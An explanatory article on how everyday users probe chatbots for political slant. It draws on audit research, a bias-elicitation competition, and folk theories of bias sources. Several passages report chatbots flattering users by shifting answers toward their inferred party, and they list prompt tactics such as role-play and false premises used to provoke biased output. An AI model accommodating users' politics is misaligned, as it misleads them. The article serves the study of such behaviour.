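# How Ordinary Users Test Chatbots for Political Bias with Their Own Questions

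## What a personal test of a chatbot's politics is

Many people ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok about politics. Hall (2025) estimates in *AI's Political Architecture* that about one in five Americans already asks ChatGPT political questions. A personal probe is a political question that a user asks a chatbot to find out whether the chatbot is politically biased. Developers, researchers, journalists and governments instead run formal evaluations, with a fixed set of prompts and a scoring rule. Personal probes are part of everyday auditing, a looser practice in which ordinary users detect, examine and report a system's faults during normal use.

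### Dana's three questions

Dana, an invented user, has been told by a colleague that chatbots lean left, and she wants to see for herself before she uses one to read up on a local ballot measure. She asks for a poem praising a recent Democratic president, then for one praising a recent Republican president. She asks whether abortion should be legal. Finally, she asks the chatbot to give only one name for the worst president in American history.

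The chatbot writes a warm, five-stanza poem about the Democrat and a three-stanza poem about the Republican, followed by a note that his record remains in dispute. On abortion, it sets out the arguments of both sides and gives no verdict. In the last reply, it doesn't pick a single president either. It says historians often rank James Buchanan near the bottom, then brings up two modern presidents, both Republicans. Dana shrugs at the abortion answer, reads the poems twice, and decides that the chatbot leans left. The test has taken her about four minutes, and she reads about the ballot measure elsewhere.

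All three questions have real counterparts. In February 2023, a tweet showed ChatGPT declining to write a poem about Donald Trump's positive attributes and then writing one about Joe Biden. The tweet drew 29 million views, according to Semafor's *ChatGPT’s creators can’t figure out why it won’t talk about Trump*, and Elon Musk called it "a serious concern". In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. The evidence he cited in *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump* was largely how chatbots responded to a single request to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Three chatbots had put Trump last. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) asked six systems Dana's abortion question in almost her words.

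### How a chatbot produces an answer

Each chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. Given all the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In a step called sampling, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Suppose that after the words "The worst president was" the model gives Buchanan a probability of 50 percent, Andrew Johnson 20 percent, and divides the rest among a dozen others. Dana sees one name, but somebody who asks a minute later may well see another.

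Random sampling hardly affects a chatbot's answer when one continuation is much more likely than the others. Brookings' *The politics of AI* reports that in the spring of 2023 ChatGPT consistently answered June when asked which month follows May, but wrote a different poem each time it was asked for one about a famous person. Dana's requests are more like the request for a poem. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) notes that, as a result, even a model that was neutral on average could give a slanted reply on a particular occasion.

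A language model trained only to predict text is likely to follow the question "What is the capital of France?" with another question, such as one about the capital of Germany. Post-training turns the model into an assistant that answers, and Timoneda describes its two main steps. Developers first show the model examples of prompts with good responses, which teach it to answer questions. Then people rank several candidate answers to the same prompt, a separate model learns to predict their rankings, and the developers adjust the language model until its answers score well.

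Deciding what a good answer about abortion looks like requires political judgement. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has published some of its decisions. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits that the company has used in training. One of these, which mentions abortion rights by name, is to discuss different perspectives "without expressing personal opinions or taking sides".

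Training also produces behavior that no written rule calls for, and the Trump poem may be an example. People at OpenAI told Semafor that the company had never made a rule about avoiding Trump. Semafor guessed that human raters had marked down all kinds of inflammatory text, and that the model had learned to avoid Trump because a lot of inflammatory text online is about him.

The system prompt is the operator's standing instructions, which the model reads before the user's first message. It is written in ordinary prose, and some of it is public. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) applies to everything Dana asked. It discourages Claude from creative writing about real public figures, which would cover both poems. It also instructs Claude to be cautious about sharing opinions on contested political topics and allows it to decline to give a one-word answer about a contested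 figure.

An operator can rewrite a chatbot's instructions in an afternoon. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that in July 2025 xAI, the company behind Grok, instructed the model to assume that media viewpoints are biased, and that users soon complained. The Decoder reported that Grok put the number of genders at "potentially infinite" on July 8 and at two on July 11, under newly edited instructions.

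Dana cannot see most of this. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, praised Anthropic for publishing its core prompt but concluded that other crucial parts remain unpublished. Developers can also add filters that block a request or alter a reply. Timoneda warns that an outsider usually cannot tell which of these layers produced a given answer.

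A refusal is a reply that declines the request, or takes no position where the user asked for one. Anthropic uses a narrower definition, counting a refusal when the model declines to help with a prompt or to answer it, so Dana's even-handed paragraph on abortion would probably pass as an answer. Timoneda counts it as a refusal because it describes the sides and endorses neither. The wider definition suits personal probes better, since Dana asked for a position and did not get one.

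It also shows how much the systems differ. When Timoneda's scripted user had, like Dana, revealed nothing about themselves before asking "So should abortion be legal?", OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 2 percent of the time, while the other five systems refused 98 to 100 percent of the time, so whether Dana gets an opinion on abortion depends mostly on which app she opens.

### Three meanings of "biased"

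Dana's verdict was that the chatbot is biased. That word covers at least three different complaints.

She may mean that the answers favor one side of contested questions, either by agreeing with it or by giving its arguments more room. Researchers check for this by placing answers on a scale. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had 43 models vote on bills, decide court cases and answer survey questions, and compared them with members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and ordinary voters. Models that looked moderate overall often took strong positions that cancelled out. The same model could be to the left of strong Democrats on one issue and to the right of strong Republicans on another, so a user who asks about only one issue may see a lean that is reversed on the next.

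Or she may mean that the chatbot treats the two sides unequally. Only her requests for poems test for this. They are paired prompts, identical except that the political side is swapped. Anthropic ran 1,350 such pairs in its evaluation, and a model scored badly if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one position and a few bullet points for its opposite. In 2023, Brookings asked ChatGPT whether Biden was a good president and, separately, whether Trump had been one. ChatGPT opened both replies by professing neutrality, but went on to list notable accomplishments only for Biden.

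The remaining complaint is about perceived slant, the tilt that readers find in an answer, whatever its cause. Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer measured it by showing a representative sample of Americans chatbot answers to questions such as whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. They asked respondents whether each answer was slanted and in which direction, then averaged the replies.

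An answer can be biased in one of these senses but not in another. For example, a chatbot might tell everyone who asks that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases, and also write an equally good essay for either side on request. Its answer clearly favors one side, but it treats everyone equally, and a reader who supports abortion rights may see no slant in it.

A chatbot can also treat liberal and conservative users differently while showing no average lean, which is harder to spot. Timoneda scores abortion answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). If a chatbot gives liberal users answers worth 9 and conservative users answers worth 1, and has equally many of each, it will average (9 + 1) / 2 = 5, the middle of the scale, though no user received that answer. Shifting answers toward the views the system infers a user holds is called accommodation. A chatbot that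 gives everyone the same balanced answer also averages 5, and so does one that always refuses, because researchers typically score a refusal at the midpoint. An average lean of zero therefore can't show whether a chatbot treats users equally.

Grok 4 scored 96 percent for even-handedness on Anthropic's paired prompts, level with the best models in the test. In Hall's survey, from late summer of the same year, respondents rated Grok the most left-slanted of the major models. The comparison is imperfect because Hall gives no version number and the two tests used different questions. But the results don't contradict each other, because a model can help both sides equally well with their essays and still sound left-wing when someone asks it about a policy directly.

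Developers divide political bias into more specific types. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five: opinions the model presents as its own, one-sided coverage, unjustified refusals to discuss politics, language that dismisses the user's viewpoint, and language that amplifies it. The list does not include perceived slant, and OpenAI used one of its own models for the grading.

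### Why many political scientists avoid the word

Aldahoul and colleagues call political bias "a term that political scientists avoid". Their reason comes from statistics, where bias is the average value of an estimate minus the true value, or E[θ̂] − θ. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos above a person's true weight has a bias of two kilos. To call a political answer biased in this sense, we would need a neutral point to serve as θ, and nobody has agreed on where that point is. Aldahoul and colleagues therefore measure which positions a model expresses and whose positions those resemble, not whether they are neutral.

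Fisher and colleagues go further and argue that no such point exists. Moderate views are also a political position, and saying nothing tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Even stating a fact can favour a side. In their example, a user asks what share of the budget should go to schools and is told that the current share is 30 percent, which the user may take as an endorsement of that figure. They still think neutrality is worth pursuing as a matter of degree.

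This problem undercuts Dana's reading of the last answer, since there is no correct list of bad presidents to compare it with. It matters less for her poems, because anyone can count five stanzas against three without knowing where the political centre lies. But she still has to assume that the two presidents deserve equal praise, and partisans will dispute that. Bailey made this kind of objection when he argued that Trump's record, including the move of the American embassy to Jerusalem, made it wrong to rank him last on antisemitism.

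The argument also fails where the facts settle the matter. Hall says of contested issues that "there is no ground truth", but recalls a refusal that readers could fault without a theory of neutrality. In February 2024, Google's Gemini would not say whether Musk's tweeted memes or Hitler had done society more harm.

"Slant" is the safer word for a systematic tilt toward one party, group or ideology, because a reader can judge that one answer leans further left than another without claiming that either is neutral.

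### From belief to trust

In four minutes, Dana went from a belief to a question, an answer, a judgement, a generalisation, and a decision about trust. Henry Brechter, managing editor of AllSides, a company that rates the political leanings of news outlets, followed the same steps. He saw the poem test on Twitter, opened a ChatGPT account on January 31, 2023, and immediately typed in its two requests. AllSides' *Biased AI?* reported the refusal and found "a clear bias", based on two replies to questions that came from an existing belief.

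Brookings still got the refusal in mid-April, but by early May ChatGPT would write the Trump poem. Anyone who had made up their mind in January now had an outdated opinion of ChatGPT.

The conclusion depends most on generalisation, the step in the chain with the least support. Some critics of the 2023 poem concluded from ChatGPT's refusal that OpenAI's employees had deliberately built the refusal in, which the people Semafor spoke to denied. Dana makes a smaller leap of the same kind when she judges the whole chatbot from three replies. If the Republican's poem was shorter by chance, she has chosen where to read about her ballot measure on the basis of a random difference.

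## How people find and test faults in systems they use

Dana tested her chatbot alone and stopped after three questions. In September 2020, thousands of Twitter users went much further in testing a suspicion about a different kind of software.

Colin Madland, a researcher, tweeted a screenshot to complain that Zoom's video-call software had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face. The screenshot showed the two of them side by side. Twitter automatically cropped wide pictures, using a neural network that estimated which part people were most likely to look at. The cropped thumbnail showed only Madland, who has lighter skin.

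In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) define everyday auditing as the ways in which users "detect, understand, and/or interrogate problematic machine behaviors" in their day-to-day use of a system. The definition covers both a lone user who notices something odd and a crowd that investigates it for weeks. It also covers experts, and several of the 15 cases in the paper began when a professor or a programmer ran into a fault while using the software for an ordinary purpose. It excludes audits in which researchers hire people and hand out tasks, because the users in an everyday audit decide for themselves what to try next.

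### From a cropped picture to a remedy

Shen and colleagues describe four phases of an audit: initiation, awareness raising, hypothesising and testing, and remediation. Users can go through them out of order or stop at any point. An audit usually starts by accident, as Madland's did, although he was already thinking about software and skin colour when he saw the thumbnail. A personal probe starts with a belief, as Dana's did, and the user then looks for evidence.

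Madland tweeted about the thumbnail and then flipped the picture, so that he and his colleague changed sides. The thumbnail still showed Madland. Other users tried their own pictures. In one widely shared thread, a user placed Barack Obama and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell at opposite ends of a long image, and the thumbnail showed McConnell in either order. Someone suggested that the software might favour McConnell's red tie over Obama's blue one. In the next image, the ties were swapped, and the thumbnail still showed McConnell.

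These tests are informative because each one changed a single thing. The flip ruled out position as the explanation, and the swap ruled out the ties. Dana asked for the Democrat's poem first, so the Republican's may have been shorter because it came second. She could have checked this the same way, by opening a new chat and asking for the poems in the opposite order.

The press covered the Twitter story, and the company promised to rely less on machine learning for cropping and to give users more control. It said it had tested the software for bias before release, but it had evidently missed this problem.

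In *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power*, DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein (2024) collected 96 cases of algorithmic harm and sorted the 169 responses they found into nine types. All the responses came from people with no direct control over the system. Some people work around the fault, like the Google Images user who expected "wedding" to return straight couples and typed "lesbian wedding" instead. Others complain to the company, go to the press, sue, or stop using the product. DeVrio and colleagues didn't rate how well each response works, but they point out that users can lose what they have won, as when Elon Musk disbanded Twitter's AI ethics team after he took over the company.

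In the cases Shen and colleagues compare, the attention a complaint drew had little to do with the strength of the evidence. Small business owners suspected that Yelp, the review site, was hiding favourable reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising. They argued about it on Yelp's forums, some sued, and the accusation became widely known, but nobody proved it. Guests on Booking.com noticed that a hotel still scored 2.5 out of 10 when they gave it the lowest mark in every category. They confirmed this by trying different combinations of marks, but hardly anyone heard about it. Shen and colleagues suggest that the business owners had more at stake and, unlike the hotel guests, had somewhere to talk to each other. The 2023 tweet about ChatGPT's poems is closer to the Yelp case, since it compared only two replies and was viewed 29 million times.

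Most people who join an audit do very little testing. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Kingsley, 2023) summarises a study of four cases. In three of them, including Twitter's image cropping, participation surged right after the first reports, and the typical user contributed one tweet. Kingsley argues that one tweet each can be enough, because in all three cases either the operator or a public authority went on to audit the software. The evidence was hard to follow because each case was scattered over several hundred separate conversations. Shen and colleagues noticed the same difficulty and propose that some users act as "synthesizers" who summarise what the others found.

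Some faults are clear from a single output. In 2015, a programmer found that Google Photos had labelled his Black friends as gorillas, and one such label was enough to justify a complaint. Shen and colleagues call this instance-based auditing. The researcher Latanya Sweeney, by contrast, needed a comparison-based audit. A search for her own name had brought up advertisements about arrest records, and to find out whether this was discrimination, she had to search for many names common among Black Americans and compare the results with those for other names. A few political complaints also rest on a single response, such as the one about Gemini's refusal to say whether Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm. But slant is a systematic tilt, so users nearly always have to compare responses to show it.

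### Personal experience as a guide

Shen and colleagues worked mainly from what users had posted, but DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, watched people search. They recruited 23 users and began with hour-long video interviews, in which each participant searched Google Images while thinking aloud. The researchers first set tasks they expected to produce skewed results, such as finding a picture of a librarian (expected to show mostly white women) or a thug (mostly Black men). Participants then made up their own searches.

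For the next 14 days the participants kept a diary of search results, recommendations and other automated output that they thought might be harmful, and 22 of them sent in 160 reports. They came across 74 of the problems by chance in ordinary use and found the other 86 by looking for them. Finally, four groups of three to five people each picked one report and wrote it up together.

Seventeen of the 23 participants drew on their background, people they knew or something they had seen in the media when deciding what to search for. One, who studied computer science, expected a search for computer scientists to return a lot of men. Another searched for "maid" because of *The Help*, a film in which Black women work as maids. A third thought of "gamer" after conversations with a partner about how few women there are in video gaming.

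People who have experienced a prejudice know where it tends to appear, which an outside auditor may not. But they may also see it where it doesn't exist. DeVos and colleagues observed participants who searched for a term because they expected biased results, found little or no evidence of bias, and still concluded that they had been right. Someone who has heard that chatbots lean left could make the same mistake when reading a chatbot's first answer.

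Participants also drew opposite conclusions from the same kind of evidence. One or two pictures of people from a minority convinced some that the group was under-represented and others that everybody was included. After searching for "beautiful woman", one participant was satisfied that all races were there, while another saw no variety of skin tones at all, though they may not have seen the same results. Fourteen participants tried to settle such doubts by comparing results, sometimes with a second search. One searched for "good neighborhood" and then "bad neighborhood", effectively using a paired prompt.

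Working in groups mainly raised doubts, and they were reasonable. When one group discussed a report that pictures of pierced ears showed only white women, a member wondered whether the pictures came from a company's advertisement rather than a search. Another group, looking at YouTube recommendations that seemed to favour men, asked about the user's age, gender, search history and privacy settings. It thought of these questions only when filling in the researchers' report form, after a long discussion. Similar questions apply to a stranger's screenshot of a chatbot. Groups also had trouble saying what had caused a result, and one settled on a mixture of the algorithm and the humans behind it.

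The study collected suspicions but did not measure how many were correct, so it is better evidence of where people look for faults than of how often they are right.

### A prize for biased answers

Google Images shows dozens of results on one page, which makes a skew easy to see, but a chatbot gives one reply at a time, so its users need other methods. *Hey GPT, Can You be More Racist?* (Guo, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2024) describes some that people used in a competition Pennsylvania State University ran in the fall of 2023. Students and staff had 20 days to get biased output from any publicly available AI tool. Entrants posted a screenshot and explained the bias they saw in it, and the winner received $1,000. The 52 participants submitted 75 valid entries, more than three quarters of them made with ChatGPT.

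Guo and colleagues sorted the entries that passed a later check into eight kinds of bias: gender, race or religion, age, disability, language, history, culture and politics. The political bias was an AI tool favouring a Democratic candidate over a Republican one. The researchers give few other details about it.

Interviews with nine entrants revealed seven strategies. Some entrants gave the chatbot a role to play, fed it false information, or claimed to be doing research. One entrant with a master's degree in religious studies stuck to that subject because they could spot a one-sided answer. Another asked ChatGPT for ten love stories and counted how few had gay characters, which let them compare many results at once, much like a page of image results.

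Two of the strategies resemble Dana's. One entrant asked a chatbot to choose between a 20-year-old and a 67-year-old for a data analysis job and to name only its choice, so that "it can't equivocate". Dana's demand for a single worst president works the same way. Others asked leading questions on controversial topics. For example, they asked for details of false statements by Trump or by Biden and checked whether the chatbot treated the two men differently.

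A screenshot shows only one reply, and the next might have been different, so Guo and colleagues rewrote 66 of the entries in a standard form and ran each one 20 times on nine language models from 2023 and 2024. For the 35 entries that asked for a choice between two options, they calculated a polarization score, |p₁ − p₂|, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of runs in which the model picked each option. A model that picks the younger applicant in 15 of 20 runs scores |0.75 − 0.25| = 0.5. These entries counted as reproduced if any of the nine models scored above 0.4. The other 31 entries asked for free text and counted as reproduced if any model gave even one biased reply. By these criteria, the team reproduced 53 of the 66 entries, or 80 percent.

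The rules are lenient. If all nine models chose between the applicants by tossing a coin, each would have about a 4.1 percent chance of scoring above 0.4 over 20 tosses. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.959⁹, or roughly 31 percent, so nearly a third of such entries would pass even though no model was biased. Any consistent preference also raises the score, even if it is justified.

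The competition shows that people without special training can write prompts that draw a biased reply from some model. It can't show how often chatbots are biased in ordinary use, because entrants were trying to provoke biased replies and couldn't win $1,000 with a screenshot of an even-handed one.

### Vibe-testing

People also test chatbots with no particular fault in mind, to find out whether a new model is any good. Users call this vibe-testing, and Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) have studied it in most detail, in *From Feelings to Metrics*. Their experiments were about programming, not politics, but the habits they describe are close to Dana's.

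In a survey of 51 volunteers recruited through sites such as X and Reddit, 82 percent said they had vibe-tested a model. The most common method, used by 73 percent, was to try tasks from their own work. About two thirds compared the outputs of different models, and 39 percent ran the same prompt more than once to see whether the answer was stable. Half made up their tests as they went along. Only 18 percent had a "golden prompt" that they tried on every new model.

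These users were more technical than typical chatbot users. Nearly half called themselves AI experts, and the same share had another technical background. Only 6 percent, or three people, were non-technical, and the detailed results list even them as "somewhat technical". The share of the general public who repeat a prompt is probably lower than this group's 39 percent.

Itzhak and colleagues also gathered 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. They used language models to help identify each test and the qualities the reviewer had judged, and checked the results by hand. Reviewers varied the kind of task, for example, or how much they left unsaid, and they judged qualities such as clarity, tone and whether the model felt human. From these comparisons, the researchers defined vibe-testing as a practice in which users personalise both the prompt and the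 criteria by which they judge the answer.

To find out whether this matters, the researchers built an automated version. It turns a short description of a user, such as a statistics student with little experience of Python who needs clear explanations, into a profile of preferences. A language model then rewrites standard programming problems as that user might put them, while keeping the task the same. Two models answer, and other language models judge the answers from the user's point of view. If only one answer works, it wins. Otherwise the judges compare the two on qualities such as clarity and fit with the user's work, weighted according to the profile.

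The researchers tested four pairs of models with four invented users. One pair was OpenAI's GPT-5.1, from November 2025, and the company's smaller GPT-OSS-20B. The table shows the share of comparisons that GPT-5.1 won on one set of 100 problems. The neutral rewording is a control that changes how the problem is phrased without adding anything about the user.

| Invented user | Original problem | Neutral rewording | Personalised problem |
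|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner student | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

In the first column of results, the problems stay the same and only the judge's criteria change. GPT-5.1 loses almost every comparison for the beginner and wins nearly all of them for the advanced developer. Its win rate under the beginner's criteria rises from 3 percent to 77 percent when the prompt changes. Itzhak and colleagues read the answers and found a likely reason. GPT-5.1 tended to give a short solution, while the smaller model explained at length like a tutor, which suited a beginner who had not asked for an explanation. GPT-5.1 could also give an explanation when the prompt asked for one.

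The effect was smaller between two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, where personalising the prompt made no difference for the beginner and changed the preferred model only for the advanced developer. The rewrites changed length, context and requested style together, so the effect can't be attributed to any one of them. The judges were mostly software. Six graduate students checked 32 of the comparisons and agreed well with the automated judges on the original problems, but the check was inconclusive on the personalised ones, where the verdicts had changed most.

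Even so, the table plausibly explains how two careful people can test the same chatbot and disagree. Dana judged poems by their length and warmth. A colleague who asked for a summary of a tax bill and judged its accuracy would have tested something else, and neither would have made a mistake. The programming experiments can't show whether personal wording and criteria affect political verdicts as much as they affect verdicts on programming.

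### What users miss

Shen and colleagues argue that everyday users find faults that formal audits miss, and they give good examples. Twitter's own tests failed to catch the cropping problem. Another company's team spent months removing gender and racial bias from image-captioning software, but nobody thought to check how it labelled places of worship. The team learned only after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as churches.

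The examples show that this happens but not how often. Shen and colleagues found their 15 cases by drawing on ones they already knew and by searching news and social media for words such as "bias" and "harm". This method finds complaints that became known, but it misses faults that users never noticed and false alarms that faded after a few posts. They call their account of the phases "untested assumptions".

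The people in these studies are also an unusual group. DeVos and colleagues tried hard to recruit a varied sample, but nobody who volunteered described themselves as "very conservative", and women outnumbered men two to one even though the researchers had invited every man who filled in the form. The researchers suspect that algorithmic bias appeals more to people from marginalised groups. The Penn State entrants all belonged to one university. Such limited samples may be tolerable in a study of image search, but they are a serious problem for studying political slant, because people look for biases they have experienced, and a panel without very conservative members would probably overlook some of what such users complain about.

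Publicity also affects what people notice. Portrait AI, an app in Kingsley's study, turned selfies into 19th-century portraits, and a few users said that it had changed their race. Most people who shared their portraits on Twitter didn't mention bias. Kingsley tentatively suggests that it didn't occur to them because no news outlet or celebrity had raised the issue. News stories have raised the issue of chatbot bias on a few subjects, such as Trump, and anyone who has seen them knows what to test. Bias in answers about zoning or trade could go unnoticed for a long time.

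Users cannot detect some faults on their own. The entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson discovered that his Apple Card had a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although her credit score was better. He found this out only because they had both applied and compared the results. A chatbot's accommodation of users' political views would be just as hard for one person to detect, because liberals and conservatives would each get an agreeable answer and notice no problem until they compared answers.

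## What users believe about the source of the bias

Dana's colleague told her that chatbots lean left but didn't say why. If the colleague had blamed left-leaning newspapers, Dana might have asked about a story she thought the papers had got wrong. She might instead have tried to make the chatbot reveal its instructions if the colleague had blamed a secret company rule. Both explanations are folk theories, which are users' informal accounts of how a system works and why it behaves as it does.

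Researchers became interested in such theories while studying social media feeds. For *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016), Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users about the news feed, which a hidden algorithm assembles, and identified ten folk theories. Some users thought Facebook showed them more from friends they often interacted with, while others thought it favoured posts that were already popular. Users also made plans based on their theories. For example, someone who believes that liking a friend's posts brings up more of them can start liking that friend's posts.

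People can have a theory about a system they have never used. In *Algorithms ruin everything* (2017), DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz analysed 102,827 tweets with the hashtag #RIPTwitter, which spread after a rumour that Twitter would let an algorithm arrange its timeline. Users with more detailed theories made more specific complaints.

Users who test a chatbot themselves may rely on a folk theory both to choose their questions and to interpret the replies. People who believed in a secret rule attributed ChatGPT's refusal to write the Trump poem to it, but the refusal fits Semafor's guess about inflammatory subjects equally well. A better test would have been to ask for a poem about a Democrat who attracts just as much online abuse, because only the theory about inflammatory subjects predicts a refusal.

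Five explanations are common in public arguments about chatbots' politics: slanted data, company rules, the owner's politics, state censorship and flattery.

### Slanted data

In the Washington Examiner's *AI explains why AI is biased against Republicans*, a columnist describes asking ChatGPT about gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party, then asking why it had ignored several Democratic states. ChatGPT replied that most media and academic commentary focuses on Republican-leaning states. The columnist concluded that if the media and universities are biased against Republicans, ChatGPT will be too. Critics quoted by Fox News similarly accuse chatbots of pushing information from left-leaning news outlets.

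ChatGPT's explanation of itself is weak evidence. The model produced it the same way it produced the list of states, by predicting plausible text, and a question that begins "Why did you ignore" makes an apology more likely. The columnist would have learned more by asking the original question in several new chats and counting the states each time.

Users who blame the media for a chatbot's bias can test this by comparing its answers on subjects where they think coverage is slanted with its answers on subjects where they think coverage is fair. If the chatbot leans equally far on both, media coverage is a poor explanation.

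The theory is partly right about training. *AI politically biased*, a Washington Post article reposted by Jewish World Review, explains that companies can choose which text their models learn from. But Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* reported in 2023 that models trained on internet text alone tended to lean conservative, and that the liberal lean appeared in models refined with human feedback. The training text therefore cannot fully explain the liberal lean in those models.

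People who complain about a chatbot's sources may also mean the web pages it looks up while answering, rather than its training data. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, a newsletter post from the spring of 2026, notes that several major news organisations have blocked AI companies from collecting their articles, which leaves more room for other sources. If an app lets users turn off web search, they can ask the same question with and without it. A slant that disappears without search probably came from the web pages.

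### Company rules and the owner's politics

Other users suspect someone built the bias in on purpose. Fox News' *Researchers discover AI can influence opinions on politics* (2026) blames "hidden design choices" and cites a test in which Google's Gemini evaluated all 100 US senators and named several Republicans, but no Democrats, as violating its hate speech policies.

That result could come from a rule against Republicans, from the model having learned from what journalists write about those senators, or from a real difference in what the senators have said. To tell these apart, a user could give Gemini the same inflammatory statement twice, attributing it once to a Republican and once to a Democrat. If Gemini condemned both equally, a rule that singles out Republicans would be unlikely.

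Companies give their models political instructions, as the published prompts for Claude and Grok show. Brookings wrote in a later article that chatbots' liberal skew was sometimes deliberate. But a secret rule at one company can't explain a lean that its competitors share. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) note in *Amazing, They All Lean Left* that recent studies found a consistent liberal orientation in most commercial models, and they treat the cause as an open question. Similar training text or similar human raters would explain the shared lean more simply than several companies separately deciding to favour the left.

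If the owner's politics were the cause, chatbots with different owners should give different answers. Some recent evidence fits this. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a TechCrunch report on a test by Convovo, a research and design studio. Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's company, recommended the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97 percent. GPT picked the Democrat even in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts.

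Other results count against the theory. Americans in Hall's 2025 survey rated Grok the most left-slanted major model. Digital Trends describes a June 2026 Washington Post test in which Grok gave more right-leaning responses than the other chatbots but still presented left-leaning arguments more often. Even Arya, which the social network Gab markets around Christian and conservative values, frequently gave left-leaning answers. An owner can evidently push a model in one direction without controlling how it answers every type of question.

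Convovo's result may also be due more to the chatbots' sources than to their training. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 percent. OpenAI objected that Convovo had used a developer interface, which does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

An owner's politics aren't always clear. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) could show Democrats a picture of OpenAI's Sam Altman with Trump, and Republicans one of him with Nancy Pelosi, to suggest to each group that ChatGPT was biased against it.

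### State censorship

People who suspect that a government is behind the bias usually test a Chinese chatbot such as DeepSeek by asking about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square or the status of Taiwan. Their suspicion is well founded, because China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values".

When a user asks DeepSeek about Tiananmen, a full and critical answer would count against censorship. So would a refusal to discuss massacres by other governments, since that would suggest a general caution about violence. A user who asks only about Tiananmen can't tell censorship from general caution, or tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter in the app. DeepSeek has released models that other companies can run, so the user can try the same question on another company's service. If the model refuses there too, the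 model itself has probably learned to refuse.

Governments can also influence answers without censoring anything. The newsletter Anchor Change reports that Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, examined more than 12,500 responses from four popular American chatbots. About 15 percent of all responses, and 35 percent of those on foreign policy, cited at least one foreign state-controlled outlet. Claude cited China's *Global Times* when asked what form of government the United States has. The newsletter's author, one of Forum AI's experts, attributes such citations mainly to what is available on the web, which makes this a problem of slanted sources.

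### Flattery

Tech Times UK's *Voters Are Turning to ChatGPT for Election Advice* (2026) quotes a user who warned that the chatbot was just a "people pleaser". Post-training could plausibly cause this, because the people who rank answers may prefer ones they agree with.

To test the theory that a chatbot adjusts its answers to the user's politics, users can ask the same question in two new chats, claiming to be a Democrat in one and a Republican in the other. Identical answers would count against the theory. They can also switch off ChatGPT's memory, which lets it use details from earlier conversations, and see whether the answer changes.

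Princeton researchers ran the memory test on a larger scale just before the 2026 midterms. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 people in five states asked their own ChatGPT accounts the same election questions, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The repeats let the researchers separate the effect of memory from random variation. Two AI judges, who didn't know which answers were personalised, rated each one from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

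With memory on, answers moved toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, a measure of how widely the ratings spread. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. These preliminary results suggest that flattery does occur, but a shift of 0.10 standard deviations would be almost impossible to notice in a single reply.

Flattery also doesn't explain most complaints about bias very well. If ChatGPT told people what they wanted to hear, Republicans would get Republican answers and have little reason to complain that it leans left.

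### How users explain bias in interviews

Few studies have asked users where they think a chatbot's politics come from. *Action, Ease & Personalization* (Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. In October 2025, the researchers interviewed 53 people in the United States and India who used chatbots at least weekly and followed current events. Participants shared their screens and explained what they were doing as they used a chatbot.

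Some users worried about bias in chatbots, while others thought chatbots were less biased than other sources. Neither group knew much about how the systems work. One person wondered, "Where does it get the information?" and had no answer. Another suspected that chatbots might secretly promote products for money. Only one asked how much weight a chatbot gives each source, and wanted Fox News and CNN to count equally.

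People who trusted chatbots also had folk theories. Several Americans believed that chatbots are unbiased because they draw on news sources with different points of view. One reasoned that a chatbot has no opinions and so can't be biased, and an Indian participant described chatbots as "nothing but a library". People who hold these theories have little reason to test a chatbot for bias themselves. Many participants checked an answer only when it contradicted what they already thought or when a mistake would have serious consequences, so they could easily miss a slant that matched their own views. Some did run a series of tests on chatbots before deciding whether to use them.

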